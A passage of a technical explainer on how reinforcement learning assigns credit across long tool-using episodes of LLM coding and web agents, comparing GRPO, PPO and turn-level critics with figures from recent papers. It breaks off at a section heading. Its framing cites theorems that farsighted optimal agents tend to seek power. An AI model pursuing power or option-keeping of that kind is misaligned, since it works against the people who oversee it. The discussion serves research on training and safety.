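# Credit assignment in long agent training episodes, and its bearing on power-seeking theorems

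## How software and web agents are trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the results, and making the actions that came before good scores more likely. Since about 2024, developers have applied it to large language models that work as agents, repairing software, operating websites or searching for information over many steps. The model acts by writing tool calls, which are requests that other software carries out, such as opening a file, running a test or loading a page. One attempt at a task can take hundreds of calls, and often the only score comes at the end.

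This raises the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which of those calls deserves credit for the result. Alexander Turner and colleagues have proved that, under certain conditions, optimal agents that care about the distant future tend to seek power, roughly by keeping many options open. Whether training on long episodes produces the kind of farsighted agent they describe depends on what the training objective counts and on how the learning rule spreads a score over earlier actions, so we first need terms for both.

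### The agent and its environment

Bug fixing is the standard task for training software agents. In the software environment of *MCP-Universe RL* (2026), a framework for training tool-using agents, a setup step checks out a code repository inside a container (an isolated space for running programs). The agent inspects and edits the code over many turns. An evaluator then runs hidden tests in the same container, and the reward depends only on whether they pass. The framework's web-search environment has no container. The agent searches, follows links and commits to an answer, which the evaluator scores against a reference.

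Reinforcement learning can train software and web agents without recordings of an expert doing the task. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* that a question, a reference answer and a reliable way to compare the agent's answer with the reference are enough. Each attempt at a software task, however, needs its own writable environment, which the training system must provision, prepare and later reset. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this cycle as an overhead that many other uses of reinforcement learning do not have.

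The harness is the software between the model and the environment. It runs the control loop, executes the tools and manages what the model reads. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes the harness from the agent itself, meaning the model plus any prompting that turns its output into actions. Training updates the model's weights but doesn't change the harness code.

A *turn* is one model response, usually containing a tool call, together with the environment's reply. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, from the prompt to the last turn. One response can contain several calls, so a trajectory can have more calls than turns. The trajectories in *Interlock* (2026) average 27.6 turns and 42.1 calls. An *episode* is the span within which training adds up rewards, which for these agents is one attempt at one task. An *outcome reward* is given once, at the end, based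 on whether the task succeeded, while a *process reward* is given for an intermediate step.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPROUT*, a system for training coding agents, give a formal version that keeps apart two things people tend to run together. The state before turn $t$ is a pair $s_t = (e_t, h_t)$. Here $e_t$ is the environment, including every file and installed package, and $h_t$ is the context, the text that the harness has kept for the model to read. One turn then goes as follows:

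$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad (e_{t+1}, o_{t+1}) \sim P(\cdot \mid e_t, a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(h_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

The *policy* $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. It assigns a probability to every possible response. Each *action* $a_t$ is a whole response from the policy, including its reasoning and tool calls. The harness executes the calls, which changes the environment according to $P$, and adds the resulting *observation* $o_{t+1}$ to the context.

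The policy depends only on $h_t$. The agent never sees $e_t$, only what its own calls have returned, so the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives everyday examples: an agent sees query results but not the database, and it learns what a directory contains only by listing it. The agent also never sees a web page's session data or server-side logic. The context can lose things the agent once saw, because a harness may summarise or drop old text to save room.

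Partial observation makes it harder to assign blame for a failure. If an agent calls the wrong programming interface at turn 12 and the task fails, it may have read the documentation and chosen badly. It may instead have made a reasonable guess, because nothing it had seen so far showed which interface was right. In Zhang's account, the call may also have been exploratory, and worth making even though it failed. A learning rule that uses only the final result treats all three cases the same way.

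### Return and discount factor

The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards possibly counting for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $T$ is the number of turns, $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$, and $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each turn of delay. At $\gamma = 1$, a reward counts in full however late it arrives. The training objective $J(\theta)$ is the policy's average return over the training tasks. If the only reward is an outcome reward $R$, every term in the return except the last is zero, so the return is $\gamma^{T-1}R$, or $R$ when $\gamma = 1$.

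An outcome reward can give partial credit. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used the fraction of requested checks that the final code passes, but set the reward to zero if the agent broke any test of behaviour that already worked. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 checks without breaking existing tests scores 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks 1 of 100 existing tests scores 0. This reward gives more information than pass or fail, but it is still one number for the whole attempt.

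The *reward horizon* is how far into the future the objective counts rewards, which depends on $\gamma$ and on where the episode ends. The *credit horizon* is how far back the learning rule carries a reward to earlier actions. A training run can have a long credit horizon even if its objective counts nothing that happens after the tests have run.

### From a score to an update

A test suite gives no derivative with respect to the model's weights, so ordinary gradient descent on the score is impossible. Policy-gradient methods work on the probabilities instead. The training system samples some attempts, finds for each response the change in weights that would make it more likely, multiplies that change by the reward of the attempt, and averages:

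$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\, R(\tau)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the trajectory and $R(\tau)$ its reward, undiscounted. The formula follows from a small piece of algebra. The probability of a trajectory is a product of factors, some from the policy and some from the environment. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms do not contain $\theta$, so their gradient is zero. The learner therefore needs no model of how a compiler or a website behaves. It only has to sample from it.

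A response is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, so in practice the update acts on tokens. The transcript also contains tool output, which the model did not write. Mehta and colleagues, like others, leave it out of the calculation.

This simplest version, known as REINFORCE, has a defect when rewards are 0 or 1. Successes push probabilities up and failures do nothing, and a success on a task the model always solves pushes as hard as a success on one it almost never solves. Subtracting a baseline from the reward fixes this. If the baseline does not depend on the action chosen, subtracting it changes only the noise in the gradient, not its average, because the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one and pushing every response by the same amount cancels out.

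The natural baseline is the return to expect from the current situation. Write $V(s)$ for the expected return from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ for the expected return after taking action $a$ there. The *advantage* is the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The advantage measures how much better an action turns out than the policy's average action in the same situation. Training makes actions with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. Transcripts don't show $Q$ or $V$ directly, and much of the variety among training algorithms comes from how they estimate them.

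**PPO** (Proximal Policy Optimization, published in 2017) estimates advantages with a *critic*, a second trained model that predicts future reward from the current situation. The basic ingredient is the change in the critic's prediction across a step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

If the critic puts the chance of success at 0.4 before a step and 0.7 after it, with no reward in between and no discounting, then $\delta_t$ is +0.3. PPO usually combines these differences over later steps, with a weight that fades with distance. It also limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy. Let $w$ be the probability of an action under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the attempt. PPO maximises

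$$\min\big(w A,\ \mathrm{clip}(w,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

so a good action earns no further gain once $w$ passes $1+\epsilon$, and a bad one no further gain once $w$ drops below $1-\epsilon$. The attempts came from slightly older weights and are a poor guide to a policy that has moved far from them. PPO's weak point for agents is the critic, which has to read thousands of tokens and return one reliable number. Zhang describes this as notoriously difficult, and gives it as a motive for doing without.

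**GRPO** (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 in a paper on mathematical reasoning, does without. It samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same task and scores each against the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

The group's average reward serves as an estimate of $V$ at the start of the task. The method keeps PPO's clipping, though some versions omit the division by the standard deviation. Every token the model wrote in attempt $i$ gets the same advantage $\hat{A}_i$, regardless of its turn.

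Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks. In each round, the model attempted 16 tasks eight times each, and the resulting 128 trajectories were used for two updates of the weights. The training algorithm was GSPO, a close relative of GRPO that computes the ratio $w$ for the whole sequence of generated tokens instead of token by token. After 108 rounds, the model solved 43.4% of DeepSWE, a benchmark that asks for new features in existing repositories. The published score for the same model before training was 31.0%. An agent can evidently learn a good deal from a rule that treats every turn the same.

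### How long the episodes are

Zhang's survey gives typical sizes for several common benchmarks. The first two rows are single-response mathematics, for comparison.

| Setting | Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 1 | 200–800 |
| AIME and similar | competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000+ |
| ALFWorld, WebShop | household tasks in a text simulation; a simulated shop | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
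| WebArena | tasks on working replicas of websites | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| SWE-bench | real bug reports from code repositories | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
| OSWorld | tasks on a desktop computer | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Zhang cites no source for the individual rows, so they are best treated as orders of magnitude. Other reports roughly agree. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), a search agent trained end to end by reinforcement learning, averaged 23 reasoning steps per task. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the median SWE-bench attempt took about 40 turns for a model with 30 billion parameters and a little over 70 for one with 550 billion.

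Papers from 2026 report longer episodes, but some figures are limits and others are lengths observed in evaluation after training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on software tasks with up to 200 turns and 256,000 tokens per attempt, and 64 attempts per task. *FC-SWE* (2026) sets a limit of 100 interactions. Most attempts may well stop short of these limits. The better figures for observed length come from evaluation. On DeepSWE, the totals that Liu and colleagues report for SPROUT's baseline work out to about 148 steps per attempt for Qwen3.8-27B, 115 for Kimi K3 and 53 for GPT-5.6 Luna, on the same 113 tasks.

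So episode length depends partly on the model, and training changes it. In the run by Mehta and colleagues, the median attempt on DeepSWE fell from 150 steps to 98. In one of the general tool-use environments of *MCP-Universe RL*, the average response instead grew from about 1,000 tokens to over 5,000 as the agent learned to chain more calls before giving an answer. The harness also affects length. When the researchers in the harness study removed its planning component, the smaller model's median fell to 5 turns and the larger one's rose from 74 to 108.

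The largest turn counts need more serious qualification because they were not measured during reinforcement learning. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce the results of research papers. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates recorded trajectories, its attempts averaged 732.7 turns. A full task could take more than 12 hours, too long for reinforcement learning to run end to end, so in that later stage they cut attempts off at time limits that they gradually raised. One session in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a benchmark with a simulated user who sends corrections, ran past 1,000 agent steps during evaluation. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) mentions agentic reinforcement learning at a million tokens, which would allow very long episodes, though a token count does not determine the number of turns. Current systems can thus run episodes of several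 hundred calls, while the turn limits published for training mostly lie between 100 and 200.

### Four attempts at one bug

A small invented example makes the methods easier to compare, because arithmetic on hundreds of turns is hard to follow. In it, a date-checking library function wrongly rejects 29 February in leap years. The hidden tests check that the function accepts 29 February 2024 and still rejects 29 February 2023. The training system samples four six-turn attempts and gives each an outcome reward of 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise.

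| Attempt | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | Finds the function, reads it, reproduces the error, fixes it, runs the existing tests, submits | 1 |
| B | Also fixes the bug, but spends turn 3 rereading a file it has already seen | 1 |
| C | Has a correct fix after five sound turns; in turn 6 deletes the leap-year check as redundant and submits | 0 |
| D | Opens the wrong file in turn 2 and spends the remaining turns editing a similarly named function | 0 |

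Attempt C would have passed if it had submitted its code as it stood after turn 5, but GRPO computes advantages without that information. The group's rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so A and B each get an advantage of +1, and C and D each get −1. In attempt C, the −1 applies to all six turns, including the one that fixed the bug.

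## One reward for a whole trajectory

In the leap-year example, GRPO gives attempt C an advantage of −1, which makes its five sound turns less likely along with the deletion that ruined the attempt. Attempt B's advantage of +1 makes a pointless rereading of a file more likely. The method needs many attempts for such errors to cancel out.

### Why the update is right on average

Suppose the agent has an even chance of writing the correct fix in turn 5. Attempts with the fix pass 80% of the time, since turn 6 can still ruin it, and attempts without it pass 20% of the time, since turn 6 can still supply it. Half of all attempts pass, so the average reward is 0.5. Before any division by the standard deviation, the fix then gets +0.5 80% of the time and −0.5 otherwise, which averages to +0.3, equal to its advantage of 0.8 − 0.5. If rereading a file makes no difference to the result, it gets +0.5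 and −0.5 equally often and averages zero.

The same holds for any turn $t$ and any baseline $b$ that does not depend on the action:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\,(R - b)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\,A(h_t, a_t)\big]$$

The average of the reward $R$ over everything that can happen after turn $t$ is $Q(h_t, a_t)$. Replacing $b$ with $V(h_t)$ changes nothing on average, and $Q(h_t, a_t) - V(h_t)$ is the advantage. This works even if the agent cannot see the whole environment, because the average also covers whatever the context leaves hidden.

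GRPO differs slightly from the formula. Its group mean includes the attempt's own reward, which shrinks the average update by a factor of $1 - 1/G$ (three quarters for a group of four) without changing its direction. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which with pass/fail rewards changes only the weight of each task. A lone success among eight attempts gets an advantage of 2.65 instead of 0.875, so tasks that the model rarely or almost always solves gain weight.

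The attempts must also come from the policy being trained, a condition that is easier to break. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) report breaking it by accident in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. Midway through training, they upgraded their text-generation software, and the new version silently excluded unlikely tokens from sampling. Scores rose at first, then fell after 5 to 10 rounds, and recovered once the team restored unfiltered sampling.

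### How the noise grows with length

Imagine an attempt of $T = 100$ turns in which only turn $k$ affects the result. Write $g_t$ for the change in weights that would make the response at turn $t$ more likely, and let the advantage $\hat{A}$ be +1 or −1. The update from one attempt is

$$\hat{g} = \hat{A}\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T)$$

Its average is the average of $\hat{A} g_k$ alone, because at every other turn the pushes cancel. In any single attempt, though, the other 99 terms are still there. Suppose each $g_t$ has the same mean squared size $\sigma^2$. Given what came before, each $g_t$ averages zero, so the terms are uncorrelated and their squares simply add:

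$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{g} \rVert^2 = T\sigma^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{A} g_k \rVert^2 = \sigma^2$$

Each variance is the corresponding quantity minus the squared average, which is the same for both. If the average is small compared with $\sigma$, rewarding all 100 turns produces about 100 times the variance of rewarding only the decisive turn. The typical error is then about ten times as large, and averaging it down to the same level takes about 100 times as many attempts.

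The argument is older than language-model agents. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the policy-gradient score as a sum of $T$ uncorrelated terms, so the score's variance grows nearly linearly with $T$. The paper uses this to argue for perturbing the weights directly, which avoids the sum.

Zhang gives the same figure for agents, saying the signal-to-noise ratio is "roughly 100×" worse at 100 turns than in single-turn reasoning. Later in the survey, Zhang says that no multiplier depending only on length holds universally. The two statements are consistent if the first describes the example above, where the terms are equal and uncorrelated, and the second describes agents in general.

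In practice, some turns add much more variance than others. If a model chooses between two options with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the variance of that turn's contribution to the update is proportional to $p(1-p)$. That is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.01 when the model is 99% sure. An attempt with one even choice and 99 routine turns at 99% has a total of about 1.23, roughly five times the variance from the even choice alone. Much of an agent's work is routine, so the real variance penalty may be well below a hundredfold.

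The penalty can also be larger. The terms in the example are uncorrelated because the squared advantage is always 1. If the advantage's size varies with what the agent did, terms from different turns can be positively correlated, and if all were perfectly correlated, the variance would grow with the square of the episode's length. The signal can also grow with the number of decisive turns. If success depends on the same habit at ten turns, such as reading a test's output before editing, the signals from those turns can add up in the same weights.

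A better baseline also changes the sum. GRPO's baseline is a single estimate of the expected reward from the start of the task. If an attempt could no longer succeed by turn 50 and a critic's estimate fell to near zero there, the remaining turns would get almost no blame. This is one reason to compute advantages turn by turn.

Outcome rewards can also be the same for every attempt in a group, which makes every advantage zero. If an agent solves a task one time in ten, a group of ten attempts has a 35% chance of containing no successes. Golubev and colleagues discard groups with identical rewards. They began with 300 tasks per round and ten attempts at each, so one round took 3,000 attempts.

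### Agents trained this way

Golubev and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model that solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real bug reports. Fine-tuning the model on 6,548 of its own successful attempts raised this to 20.5%. They then trained it with a variant of GRPO that gives each attempt a single advantage. The reward was 1 if the attempt passed the hidden tests and 0 if it failed, minus a penalty that grew after the tenth turn.

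Together AI trained its agent *DeepSWE* (2025; not the benchmark of the same name) from Qwen3-32B without the fine-tuning. It used 4,500 tasks, a 0/1 reward and 512 attempts per round. It compared each attempt's reward with the average of the others in its group, and did not divide the result by the standard deviation.

The 2026 systems use smaller models. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 3,606 existing tasks with no new algorithm. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) worked on travel planning instead of software. Their agent looks up flights, hotels and restaurants, then writes an itinerary that must satisfy every constraint in the request.

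| Source | Model | Length of an attempt | Benchmark | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | at most 40 turns, later 80 | SWE-bench Verified | 20.5% | 39.0% |
| Together AI | Qwen3-32B | at most 100 steps in evaluation | SWE-bench Verified | 23% | 42.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | at most 100 turns | SWE-bench Verified (483 tasks) | 47.4% | 62.0% |
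| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | about 9 tool calls in the demonstrations | TravelPlanner | 19.7% | 60.9% |

The starting models and harnesses differ, so only the gain within each row means much. All four gains are large. With better training data, the Arctic-SWE model reached 65.0%.

The evidence that longer episodes helped is weaker. When Golubev and colleagues doubled the turn limit and the context length, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 35.7% to 39.0%. On two sets of newer tasks, the scores went from 36.5% to 35.0% and from 31.2% to 31.7%, both within the margin of error. The team had also switched to harder problems, so the gain on SWE-bench Verified may not come from length. They describe spreading one advantage over thousands of tokens as "noisy and inefficient".

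In Together AI's example of this noise, an agent fixes the bug within ten steps and then patches random files, but the tests still pass. The useless edits are rewarded along with the fix, and training can collapse as such habits accumulate. To address this, the team trained only on attempts that ended before reaching a limit.

Arctic-SWE's developers tested for this kind of failure by training repeatedly on 160 tasks that the model had already solved at least once in four tries, to see whether it could learn them and retain what it learned. Two public training recipes reached about 70% and then became unstable. In one of them, the harness answered malformed tool calls with a hint and let the attempt continue. Malformed calls in attempts that later passed therefore received the same positive advantage as everything else in the attempt, and performance collapsed by the eleventh pass over the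 tasks.

Giving zero reward to any attempt with an invalid call postponed the collapse to the 42nd pass. A stricter check on the raw text prevented it and held success at about 80%. Liu and colleagues reached 95.8% only after they also fixed mismatches between the software that generated attempts and the software that trained on them. Each attempt still received a single reward throughout, so some of the damage that seems to come from coarse credit actually comes from rewarding the wrong attempts or from engineering faults.

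Wu and colleagues tested how much information the final score needs to contain. They compared a pass/fail reward with scores that gave partial credit for each satisfied constraint, and with a curriculum that moved from partial credit to pass/fail. The best alternative beat pass/fail at all three model sizes, by 34.9% to 33.8% at 1.5 billion parameters, 49.9% to 46.6% at 3 billion, and 62.8% to 60.9% at 7 billion. They conclude that outcome-only feedback is insufficient for long trajectories.

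That conclusion is too strong for these numbers. The gaps range from 1.1 to 3.3 points, which could be due to chance on 1,000 test tasks, and fine-tuning alone scored only 6.9%, 12.2% and 19.7%. Every reward in the comparison also comes at the end and applies to the whole attempt, so the experiment does not test finer credit assignment.

The choice of tasks mattered far more. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 25.9% when trained only on hard requests and 49.9% when trained on a mixture, because successes on hard requests were so rare that most groups provided no learning signal. Plain GRPO was the best of three algorithms at 7 billion parameters, scoring 62.8% against 58.4% and 58.3%, but the worst at 1.5 billion.

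### The echo trap

The best-known failure of this kind of training comes from much shorter episodes. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on a two-armed bandit, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Frozen Lake (crossing a slippery grid without falling into a hole) and a simulated shop. Attempts had at most five turns and ten actions, and each round used 16 attempts at each of 8 starting situations.

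In the bandit task and Sokoban, success rose and then collapsed. Early responses in the bandit task reasoned in varied ways about what reward each arm might give, but late ones repeated a fixed template. The researchers named this the *echo trap*. The model trains on its own output, reinforces whichever phrasing happened to be rewarded, and stops exploring.

A drop in the spread of rewards within groups was an early warning sign that average reward would fall. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread dropped sharply at update 40, while average reward held up until update 90. In the bandit task, the spread reached its lowest point around update 70, and reward peaked at update 120. The size of the gradient then jumped suddenly at about update 170, after which recovery was unlikely.

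Zhang attributes the trap to whole-trajectory credit, which makes the gradient too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones. RAGEN's results fit this poorly. Training collapsed even on the bandit task, which has a single turn and so no long trajectory over which to spread credit. PPO, which uses a critic to give each token its own advantage, also collapsed on the bandit task and Sokoban, though later than GRPO, and it was less stable than GRPO on Frozen Lake. Wang and colleagues suspect that training amplifies shortcuts the model already has. Noisy credit may speed this up, but it can't be the whole cause of the trap.

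As a remedy, they trained only on the starting situations where the 16 attempts differed most in reward. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the top 75% of situations delayed the collapse from update 100 to update 140, and keeping the top half prevented it. The filtering helped less with GRPO. Training in the simulated shop never collapsed, probably because the model was already fairly good at that task.

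### Whether the optimizer matters

Another way to handle a noisy gradient is to change the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Most training uses Adam, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It factors the gradient as $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strength of the gradient in each direction, and steps along $-UV^\top$, which makes all those strengths equal. The step size then doesn't depend on the gradient's size, so one extreme batch cannot move a layer very far. However, weak directions get as large a step as strong ones, whether they contain signal or noise.

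Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this on bug fixing with MiniCPM5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon*. They ran one attempt per task instead of a group, so that training did not have to wait for the slowest attempt, and used each task's past results as the baseline. Their full recipe added several other changes to Muon, including penalties of up to 0.25 on individual turns for tool errors and overlong responses. With both models, the recipe ended with higher success than the comparison method did with either Adam or Muon, and several of the Adam runs declined over time.

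The title claims more than the evidence supports. The success rates come from the training tasks, and the curves show the longest available run of most configurations. The gain over the baseline that also used Muon must come from the other changes. Arctic-SWE is close to a counterexample. It trained the same Qwen3.5-4B on tasks from the same collection with AdamW, a version of Adam, and the score stayed near 60% on SWE-bench Verified from update 200 to update 440. But it used groups of attempts, so Muon may still help when each task gets only one attempt.

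### What the training improves

A higher success rate after training may or may not come from better decisions at every turn. To find out, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO training. They put both versions in the same situations and sampled 16 actions from each version per situation. In FrozenLake, they could compute the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, a multi-turn programming task, they scored the code at each step by the share of unit tests it passed.

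The trained model chose better in only 42.8% of FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the comparison, the figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. The trained model also finished the task more often after these mistakes, 51.3% against 38.6% in FrozenLake and 38.5% against 22.9% in DeepCoder-MT. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average score of single steps fell by 0.097.

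So the training mostly taught the agent to recover from mistakes. The step scores have limits, since a diagnostic step that leaves the code broken scores badly even if it reveals the cause, and a good move for a perfect player may be wrong for one that makes mistakes. But we should expect this result from an outcome reward, because an attempt that makes a mistake and recovers earns as much as a clean one.

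The habit hurts performance when turns are limited. Zhu and colleagues measured how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded under different turn limits. With the full ten turns of DeepCoder-MT, GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 48.3% to 59.0%. With a quarter of that limit, the trained model scored 29.2%, below the original model's 34.0%.

Finer credit assignment helped in FrozenLake but not in DeepCoder-MT. At a quarter of the budget in FrozenLake, PPO reached 38.5% and GiGPO, which uses turn-level advantages, reached 38.4%, compared with 28.7% for GRPO. In DeepCoder-MT, all three finished within a point of one another and below the starting model.

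The researchers then kept GRPO and its single reward but varied the turn limit during training, from a tenth of the maximum to the full maximum, and told the model how many turns remained. An attempt that ran out of turns got zero, so early mistakes could now lower the reward. With a quarter of the turn budget, scores rose to 37.6% on FrozenLake and 38.1% on DeepCoder-MT. Scores with the full budget also rose slightly.

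## Advantages computed turn by turn

GRPO assigns the same negative advantage to every turn of attempt C. Turn-level methods compute a separate advantage for each turn, so training can make the deletion in turn 6 less likely without also making the fix less likely. These methods can keep the same outcome reward, but they compare each turn with what usually follows from the same situation instead of with the average attempt at the task.

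### The turn as the unit of action

Training software for language models usually counts every token as an action, a convention left over from tasks with a single response. In an agent's attempt, this mixes two kinds of step. Within a response, each step adds one token. When a tool call ends, the environment adds a block of output, perhaps thousands of tokens long, that the model could not fully predict. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a critic trained on both kinds of step drifts towards an average and fits neither well.

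The turn-level decision process treats each response as one action and the context $h_t$ as the state. If an attempt has 100 turns of 500 tokens each, it contains 100 decisions instead of 50,000. The update still applies to individual tokens, but all tokens in a response normally share one advantage.

Counting in turns also makes discounting practical. With a discount factor of 0.99 per turn, a reward ten turns away keeps 90% of its value. If the same factor is applied per token, a reward 1,000 tokens away keeps about 0.004%, so the early part of an attempt gets almost no signal. Li and colleagues found that token-level PPO works only without discounting, while the turn-level version leaves room to tune the discount factor.

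### Generalized advantage estimation

PPO's usual way of turning a critic's predictions into an advantage is called *generalized advantage estimation*. Applied to turns, it adds up the changes in prediction $\delta_t$, with later turns counting for less:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat{A}_{t+1}$$

The calculation runs backwards from the last turn, after which the predicted return is zero. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the later changes count. At $\lambda = 0$, only the change across the turn itself counts. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the actual return from turn $t$ onwards minus $V(h_t)$.

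Suppose the first five turns of attempt C were the same as those of attempt A, and a critic estimated the chance of success before each one. With no discounting, the advantages come out as follows:

| Turn of attempt C | Estimate before the turn | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.9$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds the function | 0.5 | 0 | −0.21 | −0.5 |
| 2. Opens the right file | 0.5 | +0.2 | −0.23 | −0.5 |
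| 3. Reproduces the error | 0.7 | 0 | −0.48 | −0.7 |
| 4. Fixes the bug | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.53 | −0.7 |
| 5. Runs the existing tests | 0.9 | 0 | −0.81 | −0.9 |
| 6. Deletes the check and submits | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

At $\lambda = 0$, the deletion gets all the blame. At $\lambda = 1$, the fix gets an advantage of −0.7, which is worse than the −0.5 it would get from GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, so adding a critic does not by itself prevent a good turn in a failed attempt from being penalized.

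The −0.7 is noise, though, not a systematic error. If nine in ten attempts that reach this fix go on to pass, the fix scores +0.3 nine times and −0.7 once. The average is +0.2, the same as at $\lambda = 0$.

Lowering $\lambda$ removes noise from later turns but makes credit depend more on the critic being right. If this critic had estimated 0.7 both before and after the fix, the fix would get no credit at $\lambda = 0$, however often it led to success. At $\lambda = 1$, it would still get the right credit on average.

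Li and colleagues got their best results with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$ in WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent had to buy something within about ten actions. These settings multiply a surprise at the end by 0.89 for each turn it is passed back, leaving 32% after ten turns and 0.3% after fifty. In a 100-turn attempt, the early turns would get almost all their credit through the critic's predictions, so these settings could fail on long tasks if the critic is poor.

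### A critic over turns

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, were early to train language-model agents with a critic that judges whole responses. Their method alternates between three steps:

1. The agent acts, and the system stores every turn in a growing buffer, including turns from older versions of the policy.
2. The critic learns two functions from the buffer. $Q(s,a)$ moves towards $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the state after the turn, and $V(s)$ moves towards the average $Q$ of responses that the current policy would give.
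3. The policy writes new responses to stored situations. The critic scores each one with $Q - V$, and a policy-gradient update applies that score to the response's tokens.

The third step doesn't need the environment because it uses the critic instead. This saves a lot of time when each turn means waiting for a website or a person. It also means the policy's training signal comes entirely from the critic, as it does when $\lambda = 0$.

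Most of the experiments used GPT-2, with about 100 million parameters. In Twenty Questions, where the agent loses a point for every question until it guesses a hidden word, token-level PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to bring its average return just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. Much of that hundredfold difference may come from reusing old data, which PPO throws away, so the difference does not measure the value of turn-level credit alone. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, tested on an easier version of the game with ten possible words, learned much faster than GPT-2.

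Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to evaluate whole responses instead of individual tokens. For responses of up to $L$ tokens, their worst-case error bound for a token-level critic is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times the bound for a turn-level one. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L = 64$, that factor is 7.6. Since both are upper bounds, the gap between the actual errors could be much smaller.

Turn-PPO is closer to ordinary PPO. It trains on fresh attempts, reads one value from the critic at the end of each tool output, and applies generalized advantage estimation over turns. Li and colleagues compared it with GRPO and token-level PPO in WebShop and Sokoban. GRPO crashed in both Sokoban runs and in one of the three WebShop runs, while neither form of PPO crashed. Turn-PPO beat token-level PPO by 0.01 to 0.03 in average WebShop reward. The gap was larger in Sokoban, where a 7-billion-parameter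 model reached 3.74 with Turn-PPO and 2.90 with token-level PPO.

To find out why GRPO crashed, the researchers removed the division by the standard deviation, removed the penalty for drifting from the original model, and put more varied tasks into each batch. None of these changes prevented a crash. The researchers attribute the crashes to uniform credit and noisy advantages, but token-level PPO avoids both and still did worse than Turn-PPO in Sokoban.

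Part of Turn-PPO's lead may come from its clipping. Turn-PPO computes the probability ratio $w$ for a whole response by multiplying the ratios for its tokens. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the response becomes 2.7 times as likely, which is beyond the usual limit of 1.2. Turn-PPO therefore clipped far more than token-level PPO did, and Li and colleagues think this made training smoother. The comparison changes both clipping and credit, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

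### Separate rewards for separate turns

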